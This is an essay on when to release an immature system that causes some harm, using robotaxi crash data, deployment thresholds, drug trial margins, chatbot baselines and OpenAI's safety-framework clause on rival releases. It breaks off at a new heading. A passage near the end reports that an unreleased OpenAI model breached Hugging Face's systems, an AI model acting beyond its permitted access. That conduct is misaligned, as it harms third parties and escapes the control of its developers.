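# What Justifies Deploying a System Known to Cause Some Harm Before It Is Mature

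## The choice between releasing now and waiting

Makers of new machines, medicines and software have to decide when to deploy them, which means moving beyond tests on recruited volunteers to use by or around the public. The decision is hardest when a system is useful but immature, with little operating experience and known faults that its makers expect to reduce. Releasing it now will help some people and injure others. Waiting will spare those it would have injured, but everyone else will have to keep using what they use today, which may be worse.

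Waymo's robotaxis, which run with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, are a current case. Waymo reports that through June 2026 they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, though they still had about 180. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that they crash less often than human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Yet on November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Three had driven into an active construction closure, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collision or injury followed.

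Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so one can accept all of it and still agree with the department's order about freeways. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, the state's utilities commission approved a larger Waymo service in August, with Sacramento and San Diego as new markets. Both that approval and the department's decision to restrict part of the service in November may have been right.

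### Small risks at scale

A low rate of harm does not stay a low number. Suppose that a system seriously harms one person in every million uses. Somebody who uses it once has almost nothing to fear. Over 100 million uses, though, the expected number of people harmed is

(1 / 1,000,000) × 100,000,000 = 100.

If a system causes an average of one harm per million uses, and the harms are independent, 100 million uses will nearly always cause between 70 and 130 harms. The chance that no one is harmed is about 37% at one million uses, less than one in 20,000 at ten million, and effectively zero (e^−100) at 100 million. Harm goes from possible to nearly certain as use grows, even if the system doesn't change.

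The hundred people who will be harmed are statistical victims, meaning that nobody can identify them in advance. A company that releases such a system can therefore know roughly how many people it will hurt and still truthfully tell each user that she will almost certainly be fine. Much of the disagreement about early release comes from which of these two facts people have in mind. Those thinking of the individual user see an added risk smaller than many that people run every day without a thought, while those thinking of the total see a decision that will injure about a hundred people.

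The assumption of independence is somewhat doubtful for software, because every copy has the same faults. In one small example, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on one day. Shared faults leave the expected number at 100 but make the possible totals vary much more, so a long period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Three forms of threshold

A deployment threshold is the level of safety a system must reach before anyone may release it. People more often defend thresholds that allow some harm than a threshold of zero harm. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary by Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND, gives the usual reasons for rejecting zero harm: far-from-perfect people go on driving while everyone waits for a perfect car, and perfection may be unattainable or too expensive. The more commonly defended thresholds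 take three forms.

One standard for release is "safer than the status quo", which lets the makers release the system once it does less harm than whatever people rely on now. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), reasoned this way in a statement in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He objected that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. Some want the system to be safer by a wide margin. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

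"No worse than humans" is a weaker requirement. The system only has to match a person doing the same task, even where the real alternative is something else, such as no service at all. Medicine has a related idea called non-inferiority, which means that a new option is not worse than the old one by more than a stated amount, so a slightly worse option can pass. The case for accepting this weaker requirement has to rest on benefits other than safety. Kalra mentions that people could make better use of the time they spend driving, and says that drivers already accept risk for convenience whenever they get into a car. Kalra also warns that under any threshold based on the average driver, manufacturers may make their cars only as safe as the rule requires.

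Under "iterate in public", the makers may release the system before it reaches parity, because public use will expose faults that they can then repair. In this practice, called iterative deployment, they release successive versions and use what goes wrong with each to improve the next. Kalra describes a "not quite there" standard of this sort for cars. The cars would crash more at first, but they might match the average driver sooner and so save more lives overall.

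The status-quo and no-worse-than-humans thresholds both apply to the system as it is today, so an examiner can, in principle, apply them with only the present version and the baseline. The case for iterating in public depends on a prediction about what release will lead to. Even if the present version fails both tests, its release can still be justified if better versions follow sooner than they would have without it. A crash record, however long, is not evidence that release brought those versions sooner. Showing that requires evidence about how fast the system improves with public use and how fast it would have improved without it.

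People who defend a release sometimes fail to separate two claims. They say that the product is already safer than a human and then, when a fault turns up, that faults are how the product gets better. Both claims may be true, but the second needs its own support, because a good safety record does not show that faults lead to improvements.

### The basic calculation

A single sum can express all three thresholds. Compare two plans: release the system now, or hold it back for a period, work on it in private, and release it at the end. The net gain from releasing now equals the baseline harm avoided during the wait, minus the harm the system causes in that time, plus the later harm avoided because the system improves sooner. In symbols,

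G = B − S + L.

Suppose that people use the system n times during the period, that the old way of doing things causes harm at a rate of b per use, and that the new system causes it at a rate of s. Then B = nb and S = ns. Suppose further that there are N uses after the period ends, that the system would by then cause harm at a rate of w if its makers had waited, and at a rate of r if they had released it early. Then L = N(w − r), and the whole sum is

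G = n(b − s) + N(w − r).

Suppose the old way harms 10 people per million uses, the new system harms 8, and there would be 10 million uses during the wait. Early release avoids 100 harms and causes 80, so 20 fewer people are harmed even without any benefit from learning. If the new system instead harms 12 per million, early release harms 20 more people during the wait. If there are 20 million later uses, and early experience reduces the later rate from 8 per million to 4, then L is 80 and early release still prevents 60 harms overall. If private testing would have reduced the rate to 4 just as quickly, L is zero and early release harms 20 more people with no offsetting benefit.

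"Safer than the status quo" means that s is less than b. "No worse than humans" lets s equal b, or exceed it by a small allowance. "Iterate in public" requires only that L be larger than n(s − b), the extra harm done during the wait. The first two tests look only at the present system, so applying them doesn't require an estimate of L. This is a large part of their appeal, but it is also a weakness, because L can be negative. Kalra warns that the inevitable crash of a car that is not quite ready could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry. A crash by a car that is safer than most drivers might conceivably do the same. The release would then lead to more deaths in the long run, even though the car passed the test when it was released.

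The sum is accurate only if each use of the new system replaces a use of the old one, because rides that nobody would otherwise have taken add to S and leave B unchanged. S also usually measures harm in incidents involving the system more than harm the system causes. Waymo, for example, counts injury crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes, judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. The comparison with human drivers is still valid because the human figures also include crashes that the driver did not cause.

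A positive G leaves some questions open because it is only a difference between totals. If a release spares 100 people and hurts 80, G shows a gain of 20, even though many of the 80 might have been perfectly safe under the old arrangement. The result is the same whoever they are and whether or not they consented, although the passenger ordered the car and the cyclist beside it did not. G also treats a benefit next year as fully offsetting an equal harm today, as if everything could be made good later. Correcting a faulty software rule does not reverse a death it caused, and some harms might be large enough to leave no later period in which to collect the benefit.

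Each letter stands for an estimate, and some are more reliable than others. For driving, b rests on decades of police records, while s rests on a few years of data from a changing product. L is less reliable than either because it compares two futures, only one of which will happen, so nobody can observe it directly.

### Collingridge's dilemma

This uncertainty is greatest when the decision matters most. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience to judge its benefits and risks, and treats its introduction as an experiment on society. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Nuclear power has been operating for fifty years, which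 is long enough to make parts of it ordinary but is a very short trial of storing its waste for 10,000 years.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, so many habits, investments and institutions depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting to release it does not solve this problem, because some effects appear only in use, and after a rapid general release people may learn of the effects too late to act on them.

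One response is to get better at prediction. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises will remain and people's attention tends to drift to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens, and use the results to change both the technology and how it enters society. Van de Poel traces this approach to thinkers such as the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured piecemeal reforms in a limited part of society, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners with limited information do best to proceed by small steps. Collingridge also recommended trial and error, with designs flexible enough to alter later. This approach demands more than "iterate in public" alone, because learning of a fault is useless if the makers cannot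 repair it or nobody can withdraw the product.

Waymo's year on the freeways illustrates the dilemma well. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the same hazard (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but in November the cars were again driving into closed work zones. Public use had exposed a real fault, which supports the case for learning in public, but the failed repair is a reason not to assume that exposure leads promptly to improvement. The state could still close the freeways to these cars with little disruption, because the service was only a year old and few people were likely to depend on it. The order would have been much harder to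 give if a large share of commuters had already sold their own cars.

### How drugs, vehicles and language models reach the public

The law handles this choice differently for different products. In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application (statute on govinfo). Since 1962, the Food and Drug Administration has had to refuse approval if there isn't substantial evidence that the drug works (Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw). The agency's current draft guidance treats one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence as the default way to meet that standard, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

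American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal regulator acts mostly afterwards, through recalls. California also requires a deployment permit for driverless cars. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state amended Waymo's permit in November to keep its cars off the freeways.

The developer of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, generally decides when to release it, usually after running tests it designed itself. Some laws add requirements, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation and, for the most capable models, an assessment of serious risks. Of these products, only drugs generally need proof of benefit before they go on sale, and regulators make exceptions even for drugs, such as when seriously ill patients have no other treatment.

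## Choosing what the system must be better than

In the calculation for early release, b is the rate of harm under the baseline, the existing way of doing things with which people compare the new system. Somebody has to choose that baseline, because the status quo varies. On a road, it is a mixture of drunk and sober people driving old and new cars. For someone with a worrying symptom, it may be a doctor, a search engine or doing nothing. Two people can agree about every crash a driverless car has had and still disagree about whether it is safer than the status quo, because they are comparing it with different drivers.

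### Which human driver?

Most people who use this standard for cars mean the average driver. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the average includes drunk and distracted driving, so a car that only equals it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To measure how much this matters, Goodall used a study in which cameras and sensors recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts had checked the crashes, and 19,732 short samples of driving without a crash, for alcohol, tiredness, distraction and other risk factors. The crash-free samples are needed to estimate how dangerous distraction is, because they show how often people drive distracted without crashing.

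Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving, which Goodall calls model driving, made up about 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Driving in general was therefore about 1.5 times as risky as model driving (0.187 / 0.123). Suppose that a driverless car has 1,600 crashes per 100 million miles, counted in the same way. Whether it passes depends on the row:

| Baseline | Crashes per 100 million miles (Goodall) | The car, at 1,600 |
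|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | 21% fewer |
| Sober | 2,010 | 20% fewer |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 8% more |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 19% more |
| Model driving | 1,347 | 19% more |

Sobriety makes little difference here because the study counted every bump, including low-speed ones that did no damage, and drunk driving is a small share of all driving. But about three in ten American road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver, so on a test that counts only deaths, the sober driver is much harder to beat than the average one. Attention matters a great deal even for minor crashes, because drivers were distracted in 52% of the crash-free samples. Distraction may not cause the whole difference, since people who look at their phones may also drive worse in other ways.

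There is a reasonable defence of using the average driver as the benchmark. Speed limiters and alcohol detectors could prevent much of the worst driving, and when Goodall wrote, American law required neither in new cars, so society seems to have accepted the risk. Goodall replies that failing to make an act impossible is different from permitting it, since the police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving. On this view, the average describes what people put up with, which may be a poor guide to what a regulator should license. The defence is stronger if the question is only how many people will get hurt, because drunk drivers are on the road and robotaxis might replace some of them.

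In a survey of 504 people by the psychologist Michael Nees, which Goodall reviews, most wanted an automated car to be as safe as the best drivers, in the 95th to 99th percentile. But crashes are so rare that the best drivers have no crash rate for a car to match. The 3,546 recorded drivers had 1,148 crashes between them, so a large share had none, and a car held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

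The cars people drive are usually older than robotaxis. American cars are more than twelve years old on average, and many lack automatic emergency braking, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found to cut rear-end crashes by about half. Some of a driverless car's advantage over the average may therefore come from equipment that a human driver could have too. The fairest test of the automation itself is probably a comparison with an attentive person driving a new car with the same brakes and warnings. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made part of this comparison in 2024, using insurance claims. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so the choice of car made little difference. The choice of baseline changes the conclusion mainly when the advantage is modest, as with the imaginary car above.

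All of these baselines assume that the passenger would otherwise have gone by car. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) rejects this assumption, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders. If a robotaxi is five times as safe as an ordinary car for the person inside, someone who switches from driving cuts her risk by 80%, but someone who switches from the bus doubles hers. The baseline for a whole service therefore combines the risks of the ways its passengers would otherwise have travelled, and it changes if the service attracts people from trains.

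### What driving law requires

Lawmakers have not all chosen the same one of these drivers as the standard. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles the test for the offence of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. It therefore describes how people ought to drive, which is better than the average, and somebody still has to turn it into numbers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The government planned to begin full authorisation in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 the standard is law but largely untried.

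Germany's best-known standard comes from an ethics commission that the transport ministry appointed. In 2017 the commission recommended that the state license automated driving only if it promises less total harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove should not prevent release. The 2021 statute that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas mostly sets technical duties instead, such as obeying traffic rules and bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when something fails.

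The United Nations rules compare the system with a human driver in specific situations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and forbids them to cause any collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To define what was preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation includes a model of a competent human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver would have stopped, the system must stop too. The draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, which was due for a vote in June 2026, kept the competent and careful driver as the standard.

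The car with 1,600 crashes would meet the German commission's standard, provided its crashes were no more severe than those of human drivers. It would probably fail the British standard. Under the UN approach, the total hardly matters, and a car with an excellent record could fail because of one kind of crash that any careful driver would have avoided. Goodall found no state or federal rule in the United States that set a maximum crash rate. The legal ground for a recall is a defect that creates an "unreasonable risk", and federal law doesn't define a reasonable one.

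The "not quite there" standard in Kalra's RAND commentary, by contrast, would allow cars that are worse than human drivers onto the road "in some capacity". That qualifier matters a great deal because the harm depends on how much the cars are driven. If driverless cars were 10% deadlier than the 2018 American rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, a thousand of them, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cause one extra death about every 18 years. If they replaced all American driving, roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, they would cause about 3,600 extra deaths annually. A standard below human level is therefore much easier to defend for a small fleet, which may be enough if the purpose is to learn. It is also easier to defend where the passenger could not otherwise make the journey, as with a blind person who has nobody to drive her.

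### Placebos, existing treatments and drift

Drug makers face the same choice when they design a trial. Suppose that 72% of patients recover on a placebo, an inert pill, and 80% on the best existing drug. If 76% recover on a new drug, it beats the placebo by four points but falls four points short of the existing drug. American law does not generally require evidence that a new drug works better than those already on sale, so this one could win approval. A placebo trial shows clearly whether a drug has any effect, and even a weaker drug may suit patients who cannot tolerate the stronger one. But a patient who takes it instead of the better drug is less likely to recover. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, says that researchers should normally test a new treatment against the best proven one, with exceptions such as when no proven treatment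 exists.

Many trials against an existing drug are designed only to show non-inferiority, which requires a margin, the largest loss the examiners will accept. Suppose the margin is two points, and in one trial the new drug does half a point worse than the old one, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data) from 1.5 points worse to 0.5 better. The drug passes because even the bad end of the range is inside the margin. In a smaller trial with the same half-point result, the range might run from 2.5 points worse to 1.5 better, and the drug would fail.

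The margin should depend on how much the old drug achieves. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance recommends making a cautious estimate of the old drug's advantage over placebo, then choosing how much of it the new drug must keep, often half. In the example, the advantage is eight points. If earlier trials were small, the cautious estimate might be only four, and half of that gives the margin of two.

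Suppose five new drugs arrive in succession, and the makers of each compare it with the one approved just before. If each is two points worse than the last, the recovery rate falls from 80% with the original drug to 70% with the fifth. Statisticians call this decline biocreep, and it leaves the fifth drug two points worse than the placebo, although every new drug passed a test for being no worse than the one before it.

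A ten-point loss is the worst case and very unlikely. A drug that is truly two points worse will pass such a trial only about one time in forty, so the chance of five in a row is about one in 100 million. Slower drift is more plausible. A trial large enough to pass an equally good drug nine times in ten will pass a drug that is one point worse about 37% of the time. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated long series of trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), they found that drift was rare unless the old drug's effect had changed since its own trials, as can happen when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Regulators can guard against drift by requiring that each new drug be compared with the best drug so far instead of the latest.

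Software makers could drift in the same way if they tested each update only against the previous one. If the baseline is the average driver, the standard may well rise, because the average improves as safer cars spread. A robotaxi that passed in 2026 might fail against the drivers of 2036.

### What would the user of a chatbot have done instead?

For a chatbot that answers medical questions there is no single old way of doing things. Imagine that, of every 1,000 people with a symptom, 20 come to serious harm through bad advice if they all see a doctor, 80 if they search the web, 120 if they consult nothing, and 50 if they ask the chatbot. The chatbot is much worse than a doctor and much better than nothing. If 10% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor, 60% would have searched the web and 30% would have done nothing, the blended baseline is

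0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 120 = 86,

and the chatbot prevents 36 harms per 1,000 users. If 60% would have seen a doctor, 30% would have searched and 10% would have done nothing, the baseline is 48 and the chatbot causes two more. The answers it gives are the same in both cases. The company that makes it may know a lot about those answers and almost nothing about where its users would have gone, and the proportions can shift if people come to trust it and stop making appointments.

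The comparison should also be between people who have the tool and people who don't. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide where to seek help. Some used a chatbot and others used whatever they normally would, typically a search engine. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better on either task than people without a chatbot. Much stronger models have replaced the ones in this study, so its figures are out of date. But a test of the models alone would have missed the problem, because it arose when people left out details or failed to pick the right answer from what the chatbot told them.

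### Marginal risk

When assessing deliberate misuse, developers usually consider a model's marginal risk, which is the harm its release adds beyond what people could do or suffer without it. A chatbot that repeats poisoning instructions available in a library adds little risk, even if the transcript looks alarming, but one that corrects mistakes that would have made a poisoner fail may add a lot.

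OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this idea to severe harm, which the policy defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses a fixed date for the comparison. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents the kind of drift that can happen with drugs. If the company compared each model with last year's models, each might add only a little help and none would reach "High". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 comparison.

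Elsewhere, the 2025 policy lets the baseline change in response to what other developers release. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (Critical is the higher level) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The policy does not separately require a public announcement for this step.

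The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use another. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80. Lowering OpenAI's figure to 85 would let fifteen times as many through its own system, but the world might be no more dangerous if all the attackers could have used the rival's model, which lets 20 through. That assumption is doubtful, because the rival's model may be less capable or more expensive, or the rival may close suspicious accounts faster. An attacker with two imperfectly guarded models can also try both.

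Critics saw a race to the bottom. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said that the race was "speeding up". They also quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who thought competitive pressure really governed its decisions. OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Its policy includes the condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

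This reply is partly successful. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would have to wait for someone else to release a dangerous model without comparable ones. But if a single developer outside the arrangement releases a model that stops 80 requests in 100, all the others may lower their safeguards to just above 80, and if another newcomer stops only 70, they may lower them again. OpenAI's condition therefore prevents it from lowering its safeguards first, but not from following others. The requirement about overall risk should limit this, but the policy does not say whether the company should measure the increase from before any adjustment or from just before the latest one. Under the second reading, five small increases could add up to a large one, just as five slightly worse drugs can. Measuring from a fixed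 date, as the biological threshold does, would close this gap.

Some evidence suggests that competition does not determine every decision a developer makes. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the cost and delay to the company's research as great. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, whereas the clause concerns what the company would do after a rival's release. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Standards that bound every developer would answer the critics better than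 the clause does, because the least careful company would no longer set the baseline.

The clause still appears to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model, Astra, as the company's first with Critical capability in cybersecurity. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no replacement.

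### Better on average, worse in some cases

Each baseline so far has been a rate, and a rate can improve while many individual decisions get worse. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows what follows when people notice the individual decisions. Its main example is a clinician who reads scans for cancer with the help of an AI system. The numbers are invented. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer, and the clinician judges 765 patients correctly on her own and 800 with the system.

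The gain of 35 is the difference between two larger groups. The system leads her to the right answer for 115 patients she would have got wrong, and to the wrong answer for 80 she would have got right. Lehner and Yeo call the 80 "counterfactual misses". Seventy are false alarms in healthy people, and ten are missed cancers that she would have found on her own. But the system also helps her find 25 cancers she would have missed, so patients as a group do better.

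A hospital acting in its own interest may refuse a system that helps its patients. Lehner and Yeo give each outcome a value, from +2 for finding a cancer to −10 for missing one, and the average per patient rises from 0.18 without the system to 0.40 with it. They then add a penalty of 30 for each missed cancer that a review traces to the system, because a malpractice suit could follow, and assume that reviews trace 80% of them. Hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so they assume that the system gets credit for only 1% of the cancers found because of it. With these additions, and smaller ones for healthy patients, the hospital's value falls to about 0.15, which is lower than without the system. The result reverses if reviews trace fewer than about 70% of the misses, but the imbalance behind it is realistic, because people notice errors that a human would not have made and have no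 record of the human errors that the system prevented.

Lehner and Yeo see the same pattern with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2023, about a week after a favourable safety comparison with human drivers, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian some 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended its permits, and General Motors later gave up the business. The state also accused Cruise of withholding footage, so one vivid accident outweighing good statistics doesn't fully explain the suspension. Still, a human driver would probably not have dragged her, and Kalra, in the RAND commentary, had attached to the average-driver standard the condition that the cars should not create new risks. Applied strictly, that condition would rule out nearly any new machine, because even one that fails less often than people will usually fail in some ways that people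 don't.

In the radiology example, decisions improve overall even though 80 of them get worse. With a different mix of errors, a more accurate system can make decisions worse overall. Suppose another system removes 30 false alarms per 1,000 patients but adds ten missed cancers, so the clinician is right about 20 more patients. Using Lehner and Yeo's values without the penalties for blame, avoiding a false alarm adds 2 and missing a cancer instead of finding it subtracts 12. The gain is therefore 60 and the loss 120. Anyone who compared only accuracy would approve a system that leaves patients worse off.

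People also judge the baseline poorly when it is their own performance. In Nees's survey, 81% of drivers rated themselves safer than the median. Lehner and Yeo expect experts also to overestimate how often they are right without the system and, after the system makes an error, to feel sure they would have caught it. They therefore advise against asking clinicians to guess these probabilities. Where a hospital can collect data, they suggest having some clinicians read the scans alone and others read the same scans with the system.

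## Showing that the threshold has been met

Once people have agreed on a baseline, someone has to measure the new system against it. This is fairly easy for common harms. But measuring harms as rare as road deaths requires so much use of the system that the evidence needed to decide whether to deploy it can usually come only from deployment.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 0.0000000109. If driverless cars are exactly this deadly, the chance that they cover n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

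(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a one in twenty chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet that does so is probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. For any rare harm, the distance required without harm is about 3 / F, where F is the baseline number of harms per mile, or about three times the average distance between harms.

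This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet with one death along the way needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and one with two deaths needs about 580 million. Stricter tests take far longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no harm occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
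| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million |

A car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing if it is tested over the distances in the last row. The distance needed grows rapidly as the improvement shrinks. For cars 5% less deadly than human drivers, it is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred test cars. A car only slightly safer than people could therefore save lives for decades before anyone could prove it was safer.

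Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulations and tests of difficult situations, followed by pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations include only crashes that people have had, so they cannot show how often the software would cause new ones.

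A pilot on real roads can provide evidence with fewer deaths by counting injuries, because reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths. If the cars only match human drivers, 10 million miles will produce about eight injuries and a tenth of a death on average, so a bad injury record will probably show up before anyone dies. This assumes that cars which injure fewer people also kill fewer. That is reasonable for the usual kinds of crash, but less so for crashes that may result from failures human drivers don't have.

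### The Insurance Institute's count

The most careful independent count of robotaxi crashes is probably the one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported.

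The researchers therefore tried to remove whatever an ordinary driver would not have reported. They started with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged duplicates and updates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually did not. The researchers included both the 80 crashes where the answer was yes and the 79 where it was maybe. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver on board.

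Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so the 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06. The difference is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The results by city vary a good deal:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million | Human drivers, per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
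| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The Austin figure means very little because it rests on so few crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes there, and they had two. With one fewer, they would have looked 48% safer than human drivers, and with one more, they would have looked 55% more dangerous. The overall figure is much more reliable. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, which might have distorted the total, but applying each city's human rate to Waymo's own mileage gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo's cars had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

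The researchers' judgments about which crashes people would report matter more. Before the researchers applied them, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, so this filter could have produced the result. But to bring Waymo up to the human rate, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, nearly half. The federal records allow a rough check because they often note whether the police were involved. They show police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the rest. If those shares, which come from all companies, also hold for Waymo's 372 crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them. Counting only those would still put Waymo's crash rate about 59% below that of human drivers.

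The study has other limits. It ends in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway trips, and it excludes freeways for human drivers too. It covers only Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data to calculate a rate, and Waymo did so voluntarily. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo was not driving. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, which makes injuries less likely. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report their mileage every month, by location. They also regard their method as unsustainable, because it requires reading every crash description, which won't be possible as the fleets grow.

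### Waymo's own figures

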